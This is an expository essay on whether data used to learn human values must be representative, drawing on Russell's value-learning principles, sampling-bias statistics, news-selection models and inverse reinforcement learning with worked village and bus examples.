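# Must training data be a representative sample of human behaviour? Value learning and the distortion in news coverage

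## What it means to learn human values from a record of behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want or approve of from data about them, so that nobody has to write it all down as rules. A streaming service does this on a small scale when it infers from a customer's viewing history that she likes courtroom dramas. The ambitious version would cover most of human life, using written, filmed and directly observed records of what people do. The approach is appealing because people are bad at stating their purposes completely, and a capable machine that pursues an incomplete objective can do a lot of damage.

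The written record of human behaviour leaves out most of what happens. People write about the unusual, the alarming and the important, and newspapers don't report that millions of people came home from work and cooked dinner. The distortion is clearest in news, because coverage of crimes, deaths and accidents can usually be compared with official counts. A system that learns from such material is learning from a selective sample, and researchers disagree about how much harm that does.

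### Russell's argument and a reader's objection

The best-known case for learning from the record comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) starts from three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, your preference is whichever life you would pick. He avoids the word "values" in the book because it suggests a moral code, and he also wants the machine to learn everyday preferences, such as which pizza to order.

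Russell thinks the data for this already exist. In an essay for the website Edge, he points to plenty of data about human actions and, "crucially, about our attitudes to those actions". He compares this with customary international law, which requires both that states customarily act in a certain way and that they do so from a sense of obligation. His 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list the same two kinds of evidence among the reasons for optimism. In a talk that year, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he said that most of what people write about is human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts not only choices but also inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as behaviour.

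Russell warns in the book that this material includes propaganda, fiction and the pronouncements of politicians, and that a machine should read what people say as moves in a game, which may or may not be honest. In the conversation after the 2017 talk he added that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", because they deal only with kings, princes and elite white men. He expects a machine to understand this bias and allow for it. This is a lot to expect, since royal chronicles do not record how many peasants they left out.

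A retired reader of *Human Compatible* who writes science fiction about robots as a hobby raised a different worry on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, divides human motives into biological ones, such as greed, selfishness and competition, and social ones, such as trust, altruism and cooperation. It argues that people often act on the biological ones, "as the nightly news makes clear", so an AI that learns from behaviour will learn lying, stealing, cheating and much worse.

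Some of those who replied separated behaviour from preference. People lie, steal and even kill, one of them wrote, but typically as a means to something else they want, and Russell's machine is meant to learn what that is. Knowing that humans do something also doesn't incline a machine to do it. Russell gives much the same answer in the chapter the reader was working through. Criminologists study crime without becoming criminals. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education will learn that he badly wants his children educated, and will look for ways to help him that hurt nobody else, rather than learning to take bribes itself.

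This works well for the bribe-taker, because the desire behind the bad act is innocent. It does nothing about people whose desires are themselves bad. In the essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell acknowledges that some humans are evil and that the robot needs a way to filter out their value systems. He tentatively suggests a test borrowed from Kant, by which a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that gives no weight to other people's well-being is inconsistent, in the sense that if everyone had it, no one would obtain much reward. In later slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), he proposed to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. He still listed the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems in 2022.

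The reader on LessWrong accepted most of what the replies said but objected that if law, ethics and morality constrain what a machine takes from people's preferences, then behaviour is one stream of training data among several and hardly the "ultimate source". One commenter answered that people also have preferences about their preferences, which a machine could learn from how they act when they knowingly try to do right. That may rescue the principle, but only by giving some behaviour much more authority than the rest, and a machine cannot learn which behaviour to privilege from a tally of how often people are cruel or kind. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad are more pessimistic. Judging by how people have behaved in the past, they think an AI that shared our preferences might cause a catastrophe as readily as avert one.

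The debate confuses two questions: whether the record is a fair sample of what people do, and whether a fair sample would teach a machine the right thing. The LessWrong post offers the nightly news as evidence of how people behave, which assumes that the news is a fair sample. Russell's criminologists and the commenters' talk of means and ends deal only with what a machine should conclude from bad behaviour, however common it is. Even news corrected to match every official count would contain some theft and cruelty, so a machine would still have to work out what to conclude from them. A badly skewed record could still teach values tolerably well if it included people's reactions to what happened.

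### Samples, base rates and coverage

We need a few terms from statistics to answer the question about the record. Suppose a city's buses make 1,000 journeys in a week and 100 run late. The 1,000 journeys are the population, the full set of cases that someone wants to know about. The base rate of lateness, meaning how common it is in the population, is 10%.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 bus journeys run late, and a newcomer tries to find out how punctual the buses are from a sample of passengers' online comments. Passengers post about 30% of the late journeys and 1% of the punctual ones. These percentages are the reporting probabilities, the chances that each kind of event gets into the record. She will find 30 comments about late buses and 9 about punctual ones, and may well conclude that the buses run late 77% of the time. Her estimate is wrong even though no passenger lied, because a journey's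 chance of entering the record depends on whether it was late, which is what she is trying to measure. Statisticians call this selection bias. If passengers had posted about one journey in twenty regardless of how it went, she would have read about 50 comments, around five of them about late buses, and her estimate would have been close to the true 10%. Those comments would have been a representative sample, in which each kind of case appears in about its true proportion.

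A record has good coverage if every kind of case appears in it, in whatever proportion. If nobody who rides the night buses ever posts, a newcomer can read comments for a year and learn nothing about the night buses. A record can have good coverage but wildly wrong proportions, and for some purposes that is fine. A traveller's phrasebook prints "call an ambulance" as prominently as "good morning", though people say "good morning" far more often, and it would be a worse phrasebook if it allotted space by frequency. Whether a record for learning values should resemble the phrasebook or a representative sample depends on what the machine is supposed to learn from it.

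### Acts, people and judgments

A claim that a dataset is representative needs to specify what the dataset represents. It could be acts (what people do), people (who gets counted) or judgments (what people approve and disapprove of), and a dataset that represents one of these well may still misrepresent the others.

A dataset that is representative of acts would contain lies in about the proportion in which they occur in ordinary conversation. It would still misrepresent people if it came entirely from one country, or from the sort of person who posts a lot. Russell's remark about kings and princes is a complaint of this kind. The choice of people matters even on his own plan, which doesn't assume a universal code. He told the magazine Noema that nobody he knows in the field thinks there is a single set of human values to put into the machine, and in *Human Compatible* he imagines billions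 of separate predictive models, one for each person on Earth. The make-up of the wider sample may hardly matter for someone the machine has observed closely. But for someone new to it, the machine has to start from what it knows about people in general, which doesn't include anyone missing from the record.

The record of people's judgments is also selective. If writers mostly record other people getting upset, as Russell half-jokingly says, then disapproval is more likely to be written down than approval. Few people write that they were content with how a neighbour behaved. A learner might therefore learn in detail what people condemn, but much less about what they like or are happy to let pass.

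Lying also shows why judgments must be distinguished from acts. Suppose, as most people would from experience, that lying is common and that people mostly disapprove of it. How often people lie is a descriptive fact, because it concerns what they do, while their disapproval is an evaluative fact, because it concerns what they approve or disapprove of. A machine that treated frequency as approval would conclude that lying is acceptable, while one that inferred behaviour from disapproval would accept nearly everything it was told as true. A useful assistant needs both facts and must be able to identify which one a question calls for.

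Researchers can test for this. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks a language model two questions about each scenario: who is likely to be selected, and who should be selected. Both questions are needed because a model that treats demographic groups equally when asked who should be selected may be responding to the question, or may treat groups equally whatever it is asked. Only the question about likelihood can distinguish these cases, because there the questioner does not want equal treatment.

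No dataset can establish that what people approve of is right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) builds on Hume's observation that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Human choices, rankings and corrections are all facts about people, the paper argues, so more of them will never settle what a machine ought to do. Designers could assume a moral framework, such as satisfying preferences, and use data to fill in the details, but the paper replies that this assumption is itself a moral commitment, which the data cannot justify. That seems correct, but it is less damaging to Russell than it sounds, because his first principle openly makes such a commitment. He uses the data only to learn what people's preferences are, though an unrepresentative record can still get those wrong.

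### How language models made the question practical

In a 2017 talk, Russell forecast a machine that would have read everything people ever wrote. Language models have brought that much closer, and developers build them in two broad stages.

The first is pretraining. The model works through a huge amount of text, including web pages, books and news, and at each point assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that word. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, which may differ from the proportions in the world. If all 39 of the passengers' comments began "The bus was", the best-fitting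 model would give "late" a probability of about three in four, even though nine in ten of the city's buses are on time.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, the developer writes principles in ordinary language and trains the model on whether its output matches them. *The Specification Trap* classes both as descriptive data, which is fair, but they differ from the news because they consist of judgments that a developer collected on purpose. The question of who gets counted arises here too, with the people who compare outputs taking the place of the kings and princes.

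The comparison with criminologists is also weaker for language models. Russell's machine has a fixed objective, to serve people's preferences, and what it reads can change only its beliefs about what those preferences are. Pretraining doesn't separate objectives from beliefs in this way. A model learns that people lie, and learns to write what a liar would write, through the same process of prediction. Its developers must then use post-training to discourage it from lying without removing its knowledge that people do. So the proportions in the text could matter more for a language model than for Russell's machine, though how much more is an empirical question.

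Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Sampling theory shows when a skewed record leads to a wrong estimate and what a learner would have to know to correct it, but not whether anyone knows those things about the web. The theory of value learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from choices, covers what would remain undecided even with a perfect record. Content analysis, the systematic counting of what texts cover, can measure the distortion in news wherever official counts exist, but it is much less help with kindness or honesty, which no agency counts. Studies of news audiences show whether human readers, who can compare the headlines with their own lives, correct for the selection.

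Researchers can compare a model's predictions about ordinary people with survey results. A mismatch could come from pretraining, post-training or the wording of the question, and the comparison alone does not show which. To trace an effect to the mix of training data, researchers have to retrain the model with a different mix and keep everything else the same.

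## What sampling theory says about unrepresentative data

The newcomer who judged the buses by passengers' comments put their lateness at 77% because passengers were thirty times as likely to post about a late journey as a punctual one. The same arithmetic applies to any record that favours some kinds of event over others. Multiply each kind's true share by its reporting probability, then divide by the total of those products:

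share of the record = (true share × reporting probability) ÷ (sum of true share × reporting probability over all kinds)

If every kind has the same reporting probability, it cancels out.

Suppose villagers have 10,000 encounters with one another in a week, and 10 of them are violent. Each violent encounter has a 0.5 probability of being reported, and each ordinary one has a probability of 0.0001. About 5 of the violent encounters and 1 of the 9,990 ordinary ones are reported. Violence then makes up 83% of the reports but only 0.1% of the encounters. A machine that tried to infer what villagers want from those six reports would be using a sample in which 83% of the encounters are violent.

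With only two kinds of event, the calculation is easier in odds. The true odds of violence are 1 to 999. A violent encounter is 5,000 times as likely to be reported as a non-violent one, so the odds among reports are 5,000 to 999, or about 5 to 1. Only the ratio between the two reporting probabilities affects the proportions. If a local paper lost half its staff and reported half as many encounters of both kinds, violence would still make up 83% of its reports. If the paper favoured violence only thirtyfold, as the bus passengers favoured lateness, violence would make up about 3% of its reports, still roughly thirty times the true rate of 0.1%.

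### Working back from the record

Someone who knows the reporting probabilities can reverse the calculation. The standard method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, weights each recorded case by one divided by its chance of being recorded. In the village, each violent report counts as 2 encounters and each ordinary report as 10,000. The five violent reports therefore represent 10 encounters and the single ordinary report 10,000, so the estimated rate of violence is 10 in 10,010, or about 0.1%.

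Survey designers rely on this kind of reweighting. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) explains that a modern probability sample doesn't have to give everyone the same chance of selection. The designers do have to know each person's chance, so that they can use it to weight the responses.

Nobody knows how likely an ordinary encounter is to be reported. Suppose an analyst guesses a probability of 0.001 when the truth is 0.0001. The one ordinary report then stands for only 1,000 encounters, and the estimate of violence becomes 10 in 1,010, or about 1%, which is ten times too high. The six reports would not reveal the mistake. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that the method is extremely sensitive to such errors because the smallest probabilities produce the largest weights. He adds that for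 virtually all large datasets not designed as samples, analysts don't know these probabilities even approximately.

A record this small is also subject to chance. In more than a third of weeks, the village's record would by chance include no ordinary encounters, and even an analyst with perfect weights would conclude that all encounters were violent. Collecting reports for several years would fix this, but an analyst using the wrong guess would still get an answer of about 1%, with growing confidence.

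Reweighting cannot correct for events that never get reported. Suppose 200 of the week's encounters are small kindnesses between strangers, which nobody writes up. Their reporting probability is zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero, and there is no report to attach it to. The analyst can give more weight to an ordinary encounter that was reported, perhaps a chat at the post office, but the kindnesses would still be missing from the data. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines a probability survey as one in which everybody in the population has a positive chance of selection.

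A milder version of this problem arises within each kind of event, because a stabbing is much more likely to be reported than a shove. If all five violent reports describe stabbings and the analyst counts each twice, the total of 10 violent encounters is right, but all 10 appear to be stabbings. Splitting violence into finer categories would help, but the analyst would need a reporting probability for each one.

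### Why a larger record does not help

Language models train on so much text that it is tempting to expect the errors to average out. Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed why they don't. For any dataset, the gap between the average in the data and the average in the population is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the data include, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, a measure of how much it varies across the population. The remaining term, *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a case's value and whether the case is in the data. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the recorded values are correct.

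In the village, *f* is 6 in 10,000, which makes the middle term about 41. The standard deviation is about 0.032 and *ρ* is about 0.65. The product of the three terms is 0.83, the gap between the 83% in the record and the true 0.1%.

Random sampling works because it keeps *ρ* small. Its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population, or less than 0.0001 for the roughly 230 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016. Because *ρ* shrinks as the population grows, a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. When people select themselves, nothing makes *ρ* shrink, so the error grows with the square root of the population, compared with that of a random sample of the same size.

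Meng's main example is the 2016 presidential election. If the race were tied and pooled polls included 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, aـsmall difference in response rates would matter a great deal. With 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters responding, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the pool would put his support at 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same amount, so for this purpose the 2.3 million answers have an effective sample size of about 400. The gap in response rates is realistic. It corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.005, roughly what Meng found for Trump voters in a large election survey that year. Anyone who treated the pool as a random sample would give it a margin of error below a tenth of a point, and Meng warns that this false confidence grows with the size of the dataset.

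Size does help when a dataset includes most of the population. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those contacted with an administrative file that covers 80% of the population. The file gives the better estimate unless its *ρ* is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, the limit drops to about 13. Written records of everyday life cover far less than half, and they are probably much more selective than any election poll. The village's *ρ* is more than a hundred times the one for Trump voters.

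Researchers cannot calculate *ρ* from the dataset alone, because the dataset contains only what was recorded. They have to compare it with an independent count, such as an election result or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses in the 2021 American vaccination campaign.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared that count with three surveys of American adults. One recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents at a time, but they came from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to people who had none at home.

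By mid-May the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse by 14. Axios–Ipsos was off by 4.2 points, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The CDC's count may have been somewhat wrong, but even a 5% error would leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

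These surveys had already reweighted their data. The Facebook survey's weights did not adjust for education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were still underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points in its weighted sample. The Household Pulse did adjust for both, and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Presumably, among people of the same race and education, those who were vaccinated were more likely to respond. Subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected the estimates either, because the surveys' errors had grown from a few points in January.

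Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in India. A Facebook survey there with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, and its effective sample size in a typical week was 2. A telephone survey about a tenth as large was off by 14 points on average. Although it used probability sampling, its effective sample size was only 9, probably because the people who didn't answer differed from those who did.

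Yang and colleagues obtained larger effective sample sizes from the Facebook data when they estimated the change in vaccination from one period to the next, or the gap between women and men in the United States, than when they estimated the overall rate. This is because an error that affects both sides of a comparison partly cancels out. In the village, if violent encounters doubled to 20 a week and reporting habits stayed the same, the number of violent reports would also double, from 5 to 10, though their share of the record would rise only from 83% to 91%. But if a new editor took more interest in crime, the number of violent reports would rise even if the villagers' behaviour stayed the same.

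### Learners who take reports at face value

An analyst can suspect that a record is selective, but the readers that Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) simulated in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* never do. These philosophers of science were studying how journalism shapes public beliefs and wanted to separate the effect of selection from that of bad reasoning.

Events in their model differ in size, as hurricane seasons differ in severity. The sizes follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and zero marks what society considers normal, though the true average may lie elsewhere. Journalists observe the events one by one and decide what to report. Readers start with a belief about the average and update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. They assume the reports are an ordinary sample from a bell curve. Each simulated reader learns from 1,000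 reports, and the researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. When the journalists reported everything, readers' beliefs closely matched the truth, so any errors under other settings come from what the journalists did.

Mohseni and colleagues tested three journalistic habits. Under hyperbole, journalists multiply the size of every event by a fixed factor, so severe seasons sound more severe and mild ones milder. Under extremity bias, they report accurately, but only on events far enough from normal. Under what the paper calls fair reporting, they match each event on one side of normal with the next event on the other side, even if one side is much more common.

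Extremity bias is the closest of the three to what happened in the village, since it requires no false statement. Readers end up with roughly the bell curve that best fits the reports. In a simple case, journalists ignore every season within one unit of normal. If the true average is zero, readers get the average right but believe that seasons vary far more than they do, with a variance of about 2.5. If the true average is 1, the reported seasons average nearly 1.7, because journalists leave out the middling seasons and hardly any very mild ones occur. Readers then believe that the typical season is much worse than it is and slightly underestimate how much seasons vary, so they expect seasons to be consistently severe.

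Fair reporting has the opposite effect. With a true average of 1 and no other distortion, it leads readers to estimate the average at about 0.4. It can partly offset the exaggeration from the other two habits, and it improved readers' estimates of the average across the settings the researchers tried.

That changed when they gave the readers confirmation bias, making them more likely to ignore a report the further it was from what they already believed. Extremity bias leaves two clusters of reports with a gap between them, and readers with different starting beliefs tended to settle near different clusters. Even readers who started with the same belief could end up with very different ones, depending on which reports they saw first. Fair reporting now made estimates worse on average, because it strengthened the smaller cluster and some readers wrongly settled there. Hyperbole leaves no gap,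 so it didn't divide readers in this way.

Mohseni and colleagues built the readers in their basic model to treat selected reports as unselected, so the readers' errors are close to a mathematical certainty. The simulation can't show whether real people do this, and the researchers present their results as hypotheses for experiments to test. They also suggest that public errors reinforce themselves, because mistaken ideas about what is normal determine what journalists find newsworthy. The simulation doesn't test this suggestion, since it keeps the idea of normal fixed throughout.

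In this model, a reader who knew that event sizes follow a bell curve, and that journalists ignore everything within one unit of normal, could fit the curve to the extreme events and fill in the unreported middle. Reweighting can't do this. Fitting the curve works only because the reader knows the shape of the whole distribution in advance, and nobody knows the equivalent for human behaviour.

Selection can also help people learn. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of textbook writers, who choose especially clear evidence for the best-supported views and leave out confusing results. A textbook is a distorted sample of the research in its field, yet students usually form more accurate beliefs from it than they would from a random sample of papers.

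### Whether a sample needs to be representative

Epidemiologists have argued over whether their studies need representative samples. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public health work may need them, but deny that scientific studies should aim for them. They point out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters choose very unrepresentative ones. In their view, a representative sample supports statements about a particular population, while scientists want general statements about nature. They argue that those come from studies that control carefully for other influences and so reveal how a cause produces its effect.

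The journal invited replies, which were friendlier than the provocative title might suggest. In *On representativeness*, Elwood (2013) agreed that a sound finding about cause and effect often carries over to very different populations, as when geneticists apply what they learned from fruit flies to humans. He also cited UK Biobank, a huge British health study in which only about 5.5% of the people approached took part. But he called representativeness "critical" when a study aims to measure how often something occurs.

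Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, called representativeness an overrated principle, but they too made an exception for estimating how common a disease is. They added that the strength of a cause can depend on how common other contributing causes are, so some causal estimates are specific to a particular population. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in their rebuttal *When it comes to scientific inference*, were pleased that the invited replies agreed with them. Nobody in this exchange thought an unrepresentative sample was good enough for measuring frequency.

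Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think the original argument failed to distinguish two purposes of a sample. Suppose a medicine works well only when patients take it with food, and few do. A representative sample will correctly show that the medicine does little good in the population as it is, but it may include too few patients who take it with food to reveal why. A sample in which half the patients take it with food will show that food matters, but it will greatly overstate how much good the medicine currently does in the population. To predict the effect in the population from the second sample, researchers would need to know what proportion of patients there take the medicine with food.

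They propose that a sample needs to match the population only in certain respects. An estimate of a cause's effect in the sample applies to the population only if the same causes are at work in both and any other influences that could alter the effect are equally common in both. The medicine trial would have to match the population on eating habits but not on eye colour.

The hamster argument is less reassuring about news, because the immunologists chose their own hamsters and know how they did it. News readers don't control which events are reported, and selection can distort an apparent cause as badly as it distorts a frequency. Suppose the villagers have 1,000 encounters with strangers and 1,000 with friends, and that 10 in each group are violent. The local newspaper reports half of the violent encounters with strangers, a tenth of the violent encounters with friends, and 1% of all the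 ordinary ones. About a third of the reported encounters with strangers will be violent, compared with 9% of those with friends. A reader would conclude that strangers are much more dangerous than friends, although in this village they are equally dangerous.

Whether value learning needs a representative sample therefore depends on the question. To learn how often people lie, a system needs either a representative sample or reliable estimates of how likely different lies are to be reported. Why people lie and how others react when they find out are closer to the questions Rothman and colleagues had in mind. A system could learn a good deal about these from a skewed record, provided that a lie's chance of being recorded doesn't also depend on the liar's motive or on how people reacted. This condition is hard for news to meet, because a lie that causes outrage is more likely to become a story.

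### Coverage and matching proportions

People use "representative" to mean different things. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed how AI researchers use the word, starting from a list of meanings that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller compiled in 1979. One meaning is a miniature with the same proportions as the population, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to a model train set. Another is good coverage of the population, which they compare to Noah's Ark.

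The two goals conflict when some groups are rare. A random sample of six of the village's 10,000 encounters would represent the village only on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of including any violence. A researcher would have to sample 5,000 encounters to expect five violent ones. Five of the local paper's six reports are about violence, so the paper is a much more efficient source for someone who wants to know what violence looks like. Its coverage of everything else is very poor, because a single report has to represent all of the week's conversations, purchases and shared meals.

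A sample that is a miniature of the population also becomes harder to build as the number of characteristics it has to match grows. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It could balance only one characteristic at a time, because combining race with gender would have left too few pictures in some groups. Chasalow and Levy call a sample that matches the population on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal", and conclude that it is impossible because nobody can check every variable and all the combinations of variables would have to match too.

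Chasalow and Levy trace the ideal of a representative sample to Anders Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed to an international meeting of statisticians that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer called his samples approximate miniatures. He reasoned that if a small barrel and a large one matched wherever anyone had checked, one could fairly infer the unknown contents of the large one from the small one. Nearly forty years later Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern sampling theory, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if it allowed valid estimates of the population with a known degree of precision, even when the sample it produced was deliberately out of proportion.

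Web text fails Neyman's test because nobody drew it by a method with known probabilities. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a sample should instead count as representative if its composition is balanced, however it was drawn. Web text could pass that test. But developers can check the balance only for characteristics that someone has measured in the population, so they still need a count from outside the sample.

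Researchers who control their own sampling can have both coverage and correct proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that used data from a survey that deliberately included extra Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, to have enough of each group to analyse. The results were then weighted to match the national population. News also heavily over-represents some cases, the rare and alarming ones, but nobody designed this excess or recorded its size.

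## What value-learning theory requires of its data

The village newspaper would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how often villagers are violent. A value-learning system has a harder task than counting violent encounters, because it has to infer what people want from what they do. If it misjudges how often people do something, it will also misjudge their values.

The standard method of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour, which is useful when nobody can write the function down. Copying the behaviour is simpler but works poorly once people's options change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement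 Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists had little evidence of how Danes would behave under a lower tax. One team inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of other tax rates. A value learner also applies inferred preferences to new situations, so mistakes in those preferences lead to mistakes there too.

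People don't always choose what they like best, so most methods assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not every time. For two acts, A and B, the usual version of this assumption is

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = *β* × (reward of A − reward of B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A over B, which is zero when the two acts are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. On the right, *β* is a rationality constant. If it is zero, the person chooses at random and we can learn nothing about her from her choices. If it is very high, she almost always picks the better option. Suppose a villager buys tea three times out of four and coffee the fourth time. The log-odds of tea are ln 3, or about 1.1, so with a *β* of 1 tea is worth 1.1 units more to her than coffee. With a *β* of 2 the gap is half as large, because a more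 careful shopper would make the same purchases with a weaker preference. When choices come in a sequence, "reward" includes whatever the person expects to follow from the act.

Economists independently arrived at the same formula, which they call the logit model. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes improved by 16–24%.

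### Selection on situations and selection on acts

Suppose the village paper sends a reporter to the market every Saturday, and she writes up every encounter she sees, peaceful or violent. Markets will be heavily overrepresented in the paper. But she is no more likely to report a fight than a chat, so her reports still accurately show how people behave there.

The general result takes one line. Selection multiplies the odds of A over B by the ratio of their reporting probabilities, and multiplying odds means adding logarithms:

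log-odds in the record = true log-odds + ln(reporting probability of A ÷ reporting probability of B)

If reporting depends only on the situation, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the learner infers the right values given enough reports. If reporting depends on what people did, the last term stays in the equation, and a learner that ignores it will mistake reporters' habits for villagers' preferences.

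In the original village, 10 of the 10,000 encounters are violent, so the true log-odds of violence are about −6.9. A violent encounter is 5,000 times as likely to be reported as an ordinary one, which adds 8.5 and brings the log-odds in the record to about +1.6. With a *β* of 1, the learner estimates that villagers find violence 1.6 units more rewarding than peace. The same model applied to all 10,000 encounters would estimate that they find violence 6.9 units less rewarding than peace.

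Milder selection wouldn't change the sign. If the paper were only thirty times as likely to report a violent encounter as an ordinary one, selection would add 3.4 and the learner would get −3.5, which greatly understates the villagers' dislike of violence. The sign flips only when the reporting ratio exceeds the true odds against the act, here 999 to 1. Newspapers report almost no ordinary encounters, so the ratio can easily be enormous.

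Transport economists have studied this problem for decades because they often interview people at bus stops and car parks, where people's travel choices determine whether they are sampled. *Sampling*, a set of lecture slides by Bierlaire, gives an example in which employees can switch pension plans. Among those who face no penalty for switching, 25% switch, and among those who face one, 15% do. A sample that includes penalised employees at twice the normal rate gets both percentages right. A sample that includes switchers at twice the rate of everyone else gives 40% and 26%. Both log-odds are then too high by ln 2, or 0.69, but the difference between them, which measures how strongly the penalty deters people, is unchanged.

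Selecting encounters by how people acted can distort the baseline rate of violence but preserve the effect of circumstances. Suppose 1,000 of the village's encounters begin with an insult and 6 of those turn violent, compared with 4 of the other 9,000. An insult then multiplies the odds of violence by about 14. In the newspaper, 97% of the encounters with an insult and 69% of the rest are violent, and the odds still differ by a factor of about 14. A learner would correctly infer that insults provoke people, but would wrongly infer that villagers prefer a fight when nobody has insulted them. Even this partial success requires the newspaper to over-report violence to the same degree in both situations, unlike the one that reported attacks by strangers more readily than attacks by friends.

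Selecting on situations can avoid bias only if the learner knows what the situation was. Bierlaire warns that leaving out a relevant variable can bias the results even when sampling ignores people's choices. If people are more short-tempered at the market than elsewhere and the reports don't include their location, a learner will take the tempers seen at the market as typical of village life in general.

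The separation between baseline and circumstances also depends on the logit formula. Bierlaire simulated travellers choosing between an ordinary train, a car and a proposed Swiss high-speed line, using a model in which the ordinary train and the car are close substitutes. Train passengers made up 13% of the population but 60% of the samples. The usual method then underestimated travellers' aversion to cost by about a fifth, and their aversion to time spent on the high-speed line by about half. Human acts are often close substitutes, such as an insult and a shove, so selection in news could distort more than the baseline.

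*An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) explains the practice of deliberately oversampling a rare choice. Researchers who do this can correct for it afterwards by reweighting the cases, as *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) proposed. In the logit model, they can instead subtract the logarithm of the ratio of the sampling rates, which is 8.5 for the village. Both corrections require knowing the sampling rates.

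### Teaching by untypical example

The argument so far assumes that the machine learns by watching people go about their business. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is often a bad way to teach. Someone who makes her morning coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot has sat too long on the hotplate. The paper proposes a two-player game in which the human and the robot both score according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. Russell, a co-author, now calls such games assistance games.

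In their example, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible* as the paperclip game, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows.

If *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then conclude that *θ* was somewhere below 0.5, guess 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By the same arithmetic, she should make one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored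 the robot would make one of each only if *θ* were exactly 0.5.

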